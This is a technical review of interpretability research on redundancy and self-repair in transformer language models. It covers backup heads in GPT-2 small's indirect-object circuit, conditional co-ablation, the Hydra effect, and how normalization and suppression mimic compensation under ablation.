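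The AND and OR labels are less certain than the toy model suggests. Chen and colleagues try to align the two searches by having them return equally many connections. If the counts match, the numbers of AND and OR connections must also be equal, whatever the model contains. They checked the labels by removing one or two connections per receiver and measuring the KL divergence. Removing two OR connections should increase the divergence far more than removing one. But, as in Peng and colleagues' test of parallel streams, removing two equal, purely additive connections would also increase it about four times as much as removing one.

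A component can be sufficient in a denoising test without being an independent source, because its restored output reflects everything it read from earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean output restores the answer, although the neuron could not have produced that output without the head.

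### How a sum starts to behave like an OR gate

Apart from the final normalization, each logit is a sum of the components' contributions, so the effects of removing components add by default. Removing one of two equal contributors therefore halves their joint contribution. The remaining one can fully compensate only if something makes the output level off as the sum grows. Thresholds, softmax and normalization can all do this. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration, not taken from published results.

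A ReLU neuron's output cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. If two writes both increase its input, removing one reduces the output at least as much while the other is present as it does once the other is gone, so the neuron can act as an AND or ADDER gate but not as an OR gate. The toy model's OR function instead starts from a constant 1 and subtracts the output of a neuron that is active only while the signal is too weak. A transformer could do the same with a bias and a neuron that activates when the signal is missing and writes against the answer.

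The softmax inside an attention head limits each token to at most 100% of the attention. Considering only the tokens "Mary" and "John", suppose two S-inhibition heads each widen the gap between their attention scores by 4.

| Gap added by each head | Attention to "Mary" with both heads | With one | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 50% |

In the first row, removing one head causes a loss of less than 2 percentage points, and removing both causes a loss of 50. In the second row, the losses are about 11 and 23 points, which is close to additive. The softmax turns a sum into an OR gate only when one sender alone is enough to nearly saturate it. This could explain why Chen and colleagues found OR gates between S-inhibition heads and a backup name mover, though they did not test this explanation.

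Normalization has a ceiling too. Suppose two components each write 3 along one direction, the rest of the stream is perpendicular to it with length 2, and the next component receives the whole vector scaled to length 1. Along the shared direction it gets

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2+2^2}} \approx 0.95 \quad\text{with both writes}, \qquad \frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2+2^2}} \approx 0.83 \quad\text{with one},$$

and 0 with neither. Losing one write costs 0.12 and losing both costs 0.95. If the rest of the stream has length 20 instead, the three readings are 0.29, 0.15 and 0, and the losses nearly add up. Normalization therefore matters most when the writes in question make up much of the stream.

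A researcher's choice of score can make two components look like an OR gate when the model has none. The softmax that turns logits into probabilities saturates, as the one in attention does. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the logit difference between two names and nothing else affects it. Their effects on the logit difference add exactly, but removing one head lowers the probability of the right name (out of the two) only from 99.97 to 98.2 percent, while removing both lowers it to 50 percent. Accuracy doesn't change at all until the wrong answer overtakes the right one.

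### Removing heads and layers

The most common evidence that transformers are redundant comes from pruning, which means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from trained models at test time, without retraining. They could remove a large percentage of the heads without a significant loss of performance, though some parts of the model relied more than others on having several heads. Voita and colleagues (2019) also pruned heads, from translation models, but kept training while a penalty pushed the heads' outputs toward zero. The remaining heads could adjust during this training, so the result showed that a smaller set could learn the task, not that the removed heads had contributed nothing in the original model.

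By 2024, researchers were removing whole layers from large language models. Gromov and colleagues deleted blocks of mostly late layers, briefly fine-tuned the remaining model, and tested it on question answering. Men and colleagues deleted layers without retraining, a method they called ShortGPT. In both cases, benchmark scores fell surprisingly little until the researchers removed too many layers.

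More recent work mostly measures how models use their depth, without trying to shrink them. Csordás and colleagues' *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skips one layer, leaves all weights unchanged, and records how much the later layers' contributions and the output each change. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this method to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including on grade-school math problems, and calls for architectures and training methods that make better use of the full depth.

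*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) ran similar tests on models trained on protein sequences. In most of these models, skipping a late layer barely changed the later computations, and the late layers mainly adjusted the model's confidence in a prediction it had already reached. According to the paper, this mirrors earlier findings in language models. In ESM3, however, the layers with the weakest effects were mostly the earliest ones.

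A late layer has few layers after it to influence, and the last has none, so part of this pattern comes from the measurement itself. That is a reason to record the effect on the output as well. The size of that effect depends on how the output is scored. A layer that raises the probability of the right token from 60 to 90 percent adds nothing to accuracy, because the token was already ranked first, but it greatly reduces the training loss on that token.

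Skipping layers one at a time also cannot show how many could be skipped together. Ten late layers that each contribute a small refinement might all be dispensable, or they might be inputs to something like an OR gate, where any one of them is enough but removing all ten loses the output.

### When the joint damage is much larger

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, used mean ablation to remove components singly and jointly from small transformers with four layers, 16 heads and four MLPs. Ye trained the models to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven, counting an answer as correct only if every number was right. Ye did not retrain the models after ablation.

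The study ranked the 20 components by how much accuracy dropped after ablating each one alone, then ranked them again by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to some of each component's weights, which is a common guide for pruning. On reversal, the rank correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. On sorting, it averaged 0.27, ranging from −0.18 to 0.64 across individual models.

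Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. These were mostly heads in the second layer. In the sorting models, ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one model, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. Another model lost 9 points on average from a single ablation and only 14 from the joint one.

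The joint drop is 14 times the average single drop of 3.1 points. Ye describes it as 14 times what the individual results predict, but if damages simply added up, removing several components would lower performance by several times 3.1 points. Across the ten sorting models, 35 heads qualified as Bloats, or 3.5 per model. At that number, the additive prediction would be about 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times as large. This is still a substantial joint interaction, meaning damage beyond the sum of the single damages.

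Ye concludes that the Bloats form a redundant circuit whose members compensate for one another. A scoring threshold would produce the same result without compensation. Suppose the correct number leads its nearest rival by 5 logits, and two heads each contribute 3 of that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays correct. Removing both puts the correct number 1 logit behind its rival, and the whole list counts as wrong. The heads' contributions to the logits add, and neither head changes its output when the other is removed.

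The gradients give some reason to prefer this explanation. In a saturated OR gate, small changes to either sender barely affect the output, which is why EAP misses such gates. The Bloats had large gradients, which we would expect if the loss still depended on each of them but accuracy did not. However, the first two layers had larger gradients in general, so this evidence is not decisive. Measuring the logit lead after single and joint ablations would settle the question more directly.

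Ye's results also raise doubts about using single ablation as the standard of importance. On sorting, removing the two most extreme Bloats lowered performance by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most extreme "Hidden Heroes", the components that the gradient ranked too low. On reversal, removing the Heroes had the larger effect, 36.4 points compared with 10.1 for the Bloats. For sorting, the gradient ranking was a poor guide to the effect of removing one component, but it correctly gave high ranks to a group that the models needed.

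### What "prunable" means

If a model keeps its score after a component is removed without retraining, the remaining components are sufficient for that score on the tested inputs. The removed component may still have been active and useful. It may have been one of two components feeding an OR gate, preempted a backup, or raised a score that was already well above the threshold.

A component that can be removed without changing the answer may still have affected later components in ways that cancel out. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder, and surviving depends on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, if a later component detects and cancels what an earlier one writes, removing the earlier component could leave the answer unchanged,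 even though its write changed much of the computation in between.

Whether a component can be pruned depends on which others have already been removed. If a layer has ten interchangeable heads and any four are enough for full accuracy, every head is prunable and any six can be removed together, which gives 210 possible sets. A study that reports 60 percent of these heads as redundant shows how many the model can lose, but not that any particular six do nothing. A second study that removes heads in a different order may keep four entirely different ones.

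## Backup heads that matter only after other heads are removed

The best-documented case of preemption in a transformer was found by accident in the IOI circuit. Most groups in the circuit contain several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers by mean-ablating all three they knew of at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, even though the model should have done badly without these heads.

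### How eight heads became "backups"

With the name movers still ablated, Wang and colleagues repeated their search for heads that directly affect the answer. Heads that had previously raised the logit difference a little were now the main contributors. One of the two negative name movers, 10.7, now raised the logit difference, and the other lowered it less than before. The researchers selected the eight heads that had an effect above 2 percent and did not already belong to another group, and named them backup name movers. They call this choice arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit.

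The eight heads are a mixed group:

| Heads | Behavior |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it, much like the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" |

Only half of the backup heads look like spare name movers. Head 9.7's role is especially unclear, because Wang and colleagues describe it as copying "John" in one place and as writing negatively in another.

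They also measured how much individual backups contribute. With only the 26-head circuit running and the three name movers removed, the logit difference was 2.11. Removing six of the backups one after another lowered it to 0.81. The largest drop, 0.42, came from removing head 11.2, which favors "John". Heads 9.0 and 11.9, tested under different conditions, each made a difference of 0.04, or about 1 percent of the full model's score.

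Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of a network's values to zero. A model trained this way might learn to cope with missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches the whole model's performance when everything outside it is ablated. A circuit can leave out backup heads without lowering this score. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers and fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46.

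They therefore added a second criterion, completeness. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the whole model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit alone. The circuit is complete if

$$\left|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\right|$$

is small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model must respond in the same way when they lose the same heads. If $K$ is the three name movers, the simpler circuit has no other heads for copying the name, while the full model still has the backups.

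A 26-head circuit has about 67 million possible sets $K$, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Their full circuit passed when $K$ was a random set or one of the seven groups, and the simpler circuit clearly did worse on these tests. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads to make the mismatch as large as possible. The mismatch reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The simpler circuit had similarly large mismatches on this harder test, so adding the backup heads fixed the failure that had revealed them but not all the others.

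These scores also depend on what the researchers ablate. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that Wang and colleagues ablated heads rather than the connections between them. A connection missing from the circuit diagram can therefore still carry information during the test if the heads at both ends are in the circuit.

### Where the lost contribution comes back

Gong and colleagues measured the handover in more detail. They used zero ablation and a single sentence template, with four samples of 96 prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 11 percent, while the heads' direct effects changed much more:

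| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

By these figures, the eight backups replaced about 44 percent of the lost direct contribution and the other 133 heads replaced about 46 percent, although Gong and colleagues credit the backups with preserving the behavior. The 133 include the negative name movers, whose opposing contribution shrinks when the name movers are removed.

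The backups were not fully dormant either, since they already contributed 0.57 in the intact model. Removing all eight while the name movers were still working lowered the logit difference by 0.30. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.30, so the joint interaction was

$$1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72.$$

Gong and colleagues found that removing all eleven heads at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone, which was 0.67. Even without these heads, the model kept about half of its original logit difference and ranked the right name above the wrong one in 71 percent of cases.

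### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

Gong and colleagues turned this pattern into a search method called conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The researcher chooses a set $S$ of heads to remove, such as the three name movers. For every other head $u$, CoAx compares the effect of removing $u$ from the intact model with the effect of removing it once $S$ is already gone:

$$\mathrm{CoAx}_u = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S\cup u}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_{\varnothing} - z_u\right).$$

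Here $z$ is the list of logits for the whole vocabulary, and its subscript shows which heads are removed. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits without using the correct answer. It is the variance of the change across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally has zero variance, so it doesn't count.

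Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 90 percent and "John" 10 percent. Removing a head lowers the logit difference by 0.1 when the name movers are present and by 0.4 when they are gone. The two variances are $0.9\times0.1\times0.1^2 = 0.0009$ and $0.9\times0.1\times0.4^2 = 0.0144$, so the head's score is their difference, 0.0135. A head whose removal lowers the logit difference by 0.4 in both cases scores zero, however useful it is.

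Squaring can rank heads that were already strong too highly. A head whose effect grows from 1.0 to 1.1 scores 0.0189, more than the nearly dormant head in the example. Squaring also discards the direction of the effect, so a head can rank highly because removing it increasingly helps the right answer.

The method needs the intact run, one shared run with $S$ removed, and two runs per candidate. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, this took about six seconds on one GPU. Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads, took six minutes.

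### A backup that looks irrelevant

Why not look for backups in the intact model? Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements there can't tell a perfect backup from a head that does nothing. Let $q$ be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are gone. A backup $b$ has activation $a_b = 1$, which ablation sets to 0, and the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right]w,$$

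where $w$ is the change that favors the right answer. The bracket is an OR gate, which drops from 1 to 0 only when the name movers and $b$ are both gone.

Now add an irrelevant head $n$, which also has activation 1 but doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact model, removing either $b$ or $n$ changes nothing. The gradient with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w$, which is also zero when $q = 1$, as in Chen and colleagues' OR gate. Any score based only on a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it therefore gives $b$ and $n$ the same value. But once the name movers are gone, removing $b$ loses the answer, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

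The proof doesn't cover some things that can be measured in an intact model: what a head attends to, what its weights copy, and whether it tends to be active at the same time as the name movers. These clues work well in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues found that the known backups gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.19 from the final position, compared with 0.03 for other heads. The backups therefore resembled name movers before any heads were removed, although a researcher would have to know what a name mover looks like to use this clue.

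### Finding the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested CoAx by checking how highly it ranked the eight known backups. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Ranking method | Needs the name movers removed? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | No | 0.603 |
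| Best gradient method (AtP* GradDrop) | No | 0.665 |
| Effect after the name movers are gone | Yes | 0.758 |
| Activity correlated with the name movers | No | 0.93 |
| CoAx | Yes | 0.941 |
| Attention to "Mary" | No | 0.96 |

Comparing the two states matters more than the exact formula. When Gong and colleagues subtracted the gradient method's score before the removal from its score after, the result reached 0.938.

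A high AUC is also easier to get when only eight of 141 candidates count as correct. CoAx's top eight heads included four of the known backups, and its top 20 included about six. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them worked better on this test, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top 20. This may be because a ratio doesn't favor heads that were already strong. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction partly because a ratio is unstable when the original effect is close to zero.

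The benchmark is somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues picked the backups by their direct effect after the name movers were removed, and ranking heads by the change in direct effect gives an AUC of 0.971. To avoid this, Gong and colleagues used only the intact model to make a second list of heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little. Three of the five were known backups, and the other two were heads 11.1 and 11.6. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, so its success doesn't depend entirely on how Wang and colleagues chose their eight heads.

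In a stricter control, Gong and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently disruptive removal would expose the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.69, and removing the induction heads gave 0.36. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed as well as on how much their removal disturbs the model.

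### Freezing the backups

A head's output may change after other heads are removed without affecting the answer. To check whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it did when the backups were free to respond.

This confirms that the response helps, but the loss is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution. Other components can also adjust to the frozen heads, which may explain the difference.

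The same test gave larger losses for some other sets of eight heads:

| Frozen heads | Further loss | Known backups in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |
| The known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| CoAx's top eight | 0.90 | 4 |
| AtP* GradDrop's top eight | 1.36 | 0 |
| Eight most correlated with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |

The fourth set contains none of the eight known backups, yet freezing it does more than twice as much damage as freezing those eight. A negative name mover could produce this result, because freezing it would keep it writing against "Mary" at full strength when it would otherwise have weakened. One ranking that Gong and colleagues tested repeatedly selected the negative name mover 10.7, and freezing that ranking's top eight heads did 1.62 of damage. A freezing test can therefore show that a head's response supports the answer, but not that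 the head is a spare copy of the one removed.

Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers gradually. At 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent removal, the backups' outputs were 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times their original size. They grew almost linearly, rather than staying flat until the name movers were fully removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that such backups are counterweights that were active all along, although it also finds that some of the eight backups don't measurably respond.

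The weights offer a possible explanation for this response. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the name movers' outputs change the queries of later backup heads, which keeps them from attending to the correct name. Without those outputs, the backups attend to it more. They need no separate failure detector because they already read the name movers' outputs from the residual stream.

### Other mechanisms and larger models

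Researchers have identified backup heads for only one task in one model, so Gong and colleagues needed another way to test CoAx elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, they removed four groups of heads and used the freezing test to measure how much each remaining head's response helped. They compared the results with the CoAx ranking.

| Group removed | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
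| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.030 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests, but averaged 0.123. CoAx predicts which heads help after a removal slightly better than chance, a much weaker result than on the known backups.

The experiments also covered eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on sequences of random tokens that repeat. Each model had its four strongest induction heads removed, and then ten more heads chosen by CoAx. The total damage was on average 6.7 times what it was when the ten heads were chosen at random, and CoAx beat the random choice in every model. But AtP* GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, averaged 6.9. Qwen2.5-7B, where the ratio was above 22, raised both averages a lot.

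This test can't easily distinguish backups from heads that were important all along, because removing either kind does damage. There may also have been few dormant backups to find. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair.

### What the word "backup" assumes

The removal data don't show whether the name movers or the backups have priority, although calling a head a backup suggests that its one job is to cover for another head. Removing the name movers reduces task performance by 0.28 when the backups are present and by 1.00 when the backups are already gone. Removing the backups reduces it by 0.30 when the name movers are present and by 1.02 when the name movers are already gone. Each group looks like a backup for the other. We call head 9.6 a name mover and head 10.6 a backup because their direct effects on this task are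 so different.

Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads also move names in a more general sample of text, so the difference between them and the name movers can disappear outside the IOI task. They also gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, bypassing the components in between, and the backups started moving names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the name movers usually act on it first on the IOI task.

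Rushing and Nanda connect backup behavior to the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many components may each improve a draft answer in the residual stream. An early head that completes a task may also write a signal that the task is done, which makes later heads capable of the same task do less. If the early head is removed, the signal is absent and a later head can do the task. They present this explanation as speculative, and the apparent lack of repair for induction heads counts against it as a general account.

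Other studies also suggest that a head's role depends on the task. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) found from their weights that the three name movers and two negative name movers each implement many relations besides copying or suppressing names. In GPT-2 medium, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that mostly the same heads copy the answer in the IOI task and in a task about object colors, but head 18.5 mattered much more for names and head 15.14 mattered most for colors.

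Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this. They thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that some could look redundant on a narrow subset of the training data. Two heads that do different things on ordinary text may overlap on sentences about Mary and John. Edelman and Gally's term "degeneracy" describes this better than "backup", since the overlap depends on context. A more precise label would also name the task and the heads removed, such as "10.6 is a backup for the three name movers on IOI sentences".

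### Claims that a capability has been located or removed

Deleting the three name mover heads causes only an 11 percent loss and doesn't remove GPT-2 small's ability to name the indirect object, even though their direct effects might suggest that the ability is located there. The small loss doesn't mean that these heads hardly matter, because other heads can take over when they are removed. Gong and colleagues warn that a behavior can seem to have been removed when the model has only switched to another route.

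Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery in general. Self-repair is usually incomplete on ordinary text, and a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of a component's importance often won't change which ones a researcher includes in the circuit. The risk is greater for borderline components and on narrow tasks, where compensation can be complete.

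Removing one head at a time can mislead even without dormant backups. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about images that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed some of the answers, and for 85.5 percent of those answers no single head's removal was enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3 percent, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect. Removing a single head still reduced the lead of the answer based on prior knowledge by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. These heads were therefore already contributing, and many answers probably stayed the same because no single reduction was large enough to change them.

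Showing that ablation has removed a capability requires a second search, for heads that may have become important after the first ablation. GPT-2 small was still 71 percent accurate with all eleven heads removed, which shows that one search may not be enough. The search should also use different prompts, because heads that are inactive on one task may be active on another.

Removing more heads until the model fails creates the opposite problem. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the eight heads that AtP* GradDrop ranked highest, accuracy on the IOI task dropped to 18 percent, far lower than when they deleted the known backups. But this removal also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much (a KL divergence of 0.47 compared with 0.09), so some of the damage was to abilities the task doesn't use.

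## Compensation that needs no spare component

When removing a component lowers a model's score less than expected, a backup is only one possible reason. The remaining writes may count for more because the residual stream now has a smaller norm, or a later component that was opposing the removed one may now oppose it less. In both cases the score recovers although no component has taken over the removed one's function.

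### A formula for self-repair

Rushing and Nanda define the self-repair that follows the ablation of an attention head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. For their head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The value can also be negative. In the toy case where component B depended on head A, A's direct effect was 4 and zeroing A cost 6, which gives −2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

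The formula lumps together everything that happens after the ablated head. McGrath and colleagues give two minimal models that show why this matters. In both, a first component writes a value and a later component responds so that removing the first leaves the output unchanged. With a value of 3:

| | First writes | Later one writes | Output | Later one writes after removal | Output after removal |
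|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In both rows, the direct effect falls by 3 and the output doesn't change, so self-repair is 3. Only the second row contains a backup. In the first, the output was 0 all along, and the direct effect of 3 came from a write that never affected the output.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They admit the name is loose, because sometimes only one head becomes more important and the compensation is incomplete.

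"The Hydra Effect" studied a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt names a person and asks for their sport. For each prompt, the researchers ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn at the last position. They then measured how this changed the direct effect of every later layer on the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

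In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers had been writing against the answer and now did so less. Both changes raised the score.

Across all prompts, the researchers added up the changes in the later layers and compared the total with the direct effect of the ablated attention layer. The relationship was roughly linear. In the middle layers, where it was strongest, later changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 2 would lower the logit by about 0.6. At layer 23, compensation explained 92 percent of the variance in the later layers' changes.

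The 92 percent figure comes from layer 23, where ablation led to little takeover by other components. Compensation shifted from attention to MLPs with depth, and at this layer almost the whole response came from MLP layers that erased less. The most predictable compensation in the study therefore resembles the erasure row of the table more than the takeover row. In the earliest layers, ablation had large total effects but direct effects close to zero, so later layers had little to repair.

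McGrath and colleagues measured only logits, so they leave open whether attention layer 20 also replaced the features that layer 18 would have supplied to other components. They also wondered why training would protect a model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use. One conjecture is that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor models that can still work without it.

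### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when one removes a single head, using text not selected for the purpose. In their main experiment, they resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. They repeated the measurement on other Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. Because a head has a noticeable direct effect on few tokens, they focused on the 2 percent where each head's direct effect was highest.

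Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes later changes made up for more than the head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction. For head 20.14 of Pythia-410M, which has substantial direct effects, the researchers found no clear relationship between the direct effect on a token and the loss from removing the head. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism or follow simple rules.

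Some attention heads in the last layer of Pythia models showed self-repair, which was especially odd because no component runs after them. These models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel.

### Normalization

After the last layer, the stream passes through only the final normalization and the fixed unembedding. The normalization divides the stream by a number that grows with the stream's length, so when ablation shortens the stream, it scales up everything that remains.

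Suppose the final stream has a component of 3 along the right answer's direction and 4 in a perpendicular direction, so its length is 5. If normalization rescales the stream to length 1, the answer's score is 3/5 = 0.60. A head supplies 1 of the 3, so its direct effect is 1/5 = 0.20. Without the head, the stream is (2, 4), with a length of about 4.47, and the answer's score is 2/4.47 ≈ 0.447. The score falls by 0.153 rather than 0.20. Self-repair is therefore 0.047, or about 24 percent of the direct effect, even though no other component changed its output.

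Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for this situation. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalization factors before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

In the example, $S/S'$ is 1.118. The first term, the gain from scaling up the existing logit, is 0.118 × 0.60 ≈ 0.071. The second term, the head's own loss after scaling, is 1.118 × (−0.20) ≈ −0.224. Their sum is −0.153. Rescaling adds 0.071 to the existing logit and 0.024 to the head's loss, and the difference, 0.047, is the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda expect the gain to exceed the added loss in practice too, because the full logit is usually larger than one head's direct effect.

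The size of the effect depends on where the head writes. If the head had instead supplied 1 of the 4 units perpendicular to the answer direction, its direct effect would be zero, but removing it would raise the answer's score from 0.60 to 0.71. Self-repair would then be an infinite fraction of the direct effect. Heads with small direct effects often produce very large fractions, which is one reason the averages are hard to interpret.

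Rushing and Nanda checked whether ablation shortens the stream. For head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, $S/S'$ exceeded 1 in 91 percent of cases with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and all cases with zero ablation. Even a ratio of 1.02 can matter, because it widens a gap of 10 logits between two tokens by 0.2. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had contributed positively to it.

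Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization repairs around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. To get a usable average, they kept only the top 2 percent of tokens and capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100. The average would also be 30 percent if normalization repaired everything on three tokens out of ten and nothing on the other seven. They point out this possibility and advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a measurement of its size.

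The 30 percent figure is sometimes described as a share of self-repair, but it is calculated as a share of the direct effect. If later changes restored 60 percent of a head's direct effect and normalization accounted for 30 of those 60 points, normalization would be responsible for half of the repair.

Unlike other kinds of compensation, rescaling can't move a token into first place, because it multiplies every logit by the same positive number, apart from constant bias terms. It can make a loss in logits look smaller, but it can't explain why a model still gives the right answer after losing a component. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or freezing the normalization factor at its original value, to keep rescaling out of the result.

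### Suppression that eases off

Some components partly cancel what earlier components have written. The best-known example is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression*, by McDougall and colleagues, describes how the head attends to a word that has appeared in the text and suppresses it when earlier components are already predicting it. On the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers raise the logit for "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers it. Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so head 10.7 lowers the logit less and "Mary" recovers part of its lead.

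Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component that reads its output adds $-0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Zeroing the first component also stops the second, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$, and self-repair is $0.7x$. This requires the second component to respond to the first. If a third component drives both, removing the first won't stop the suppression.

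McGrath and colleagues had found erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for it in single neurons. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, just before the final MLP layer, and looked at the tokens where that layer repaired most. The neuron that repaired most had usually been lowering the right token's logit and did so less after the ablation, although the layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit.

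A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10 percent of the direct effect of head 30.8 in more than 40 percent of cases. However, Rushing and Nanda picked the most helpful neurons after seeing the results for each token. When thousands of neurons shift up and down a little, some will always be at the top, and the combined gains of the top few can exceed the whole layer's net repair. They estimate that about 40 percent of the neurons changed by small amounts that mostly canceled out. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was normally a suppressor.

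The helpful neurons also differed between prompts. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens, so the head has no fixed group of backup neurons.

### Layers that undo the layer before

Suppression may be much more common than these cases suggest. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared layers' writes, the vectors they add to the stream, in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's write tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers' writes was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. If two writes have equal length and a cosine similarity of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Writes from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

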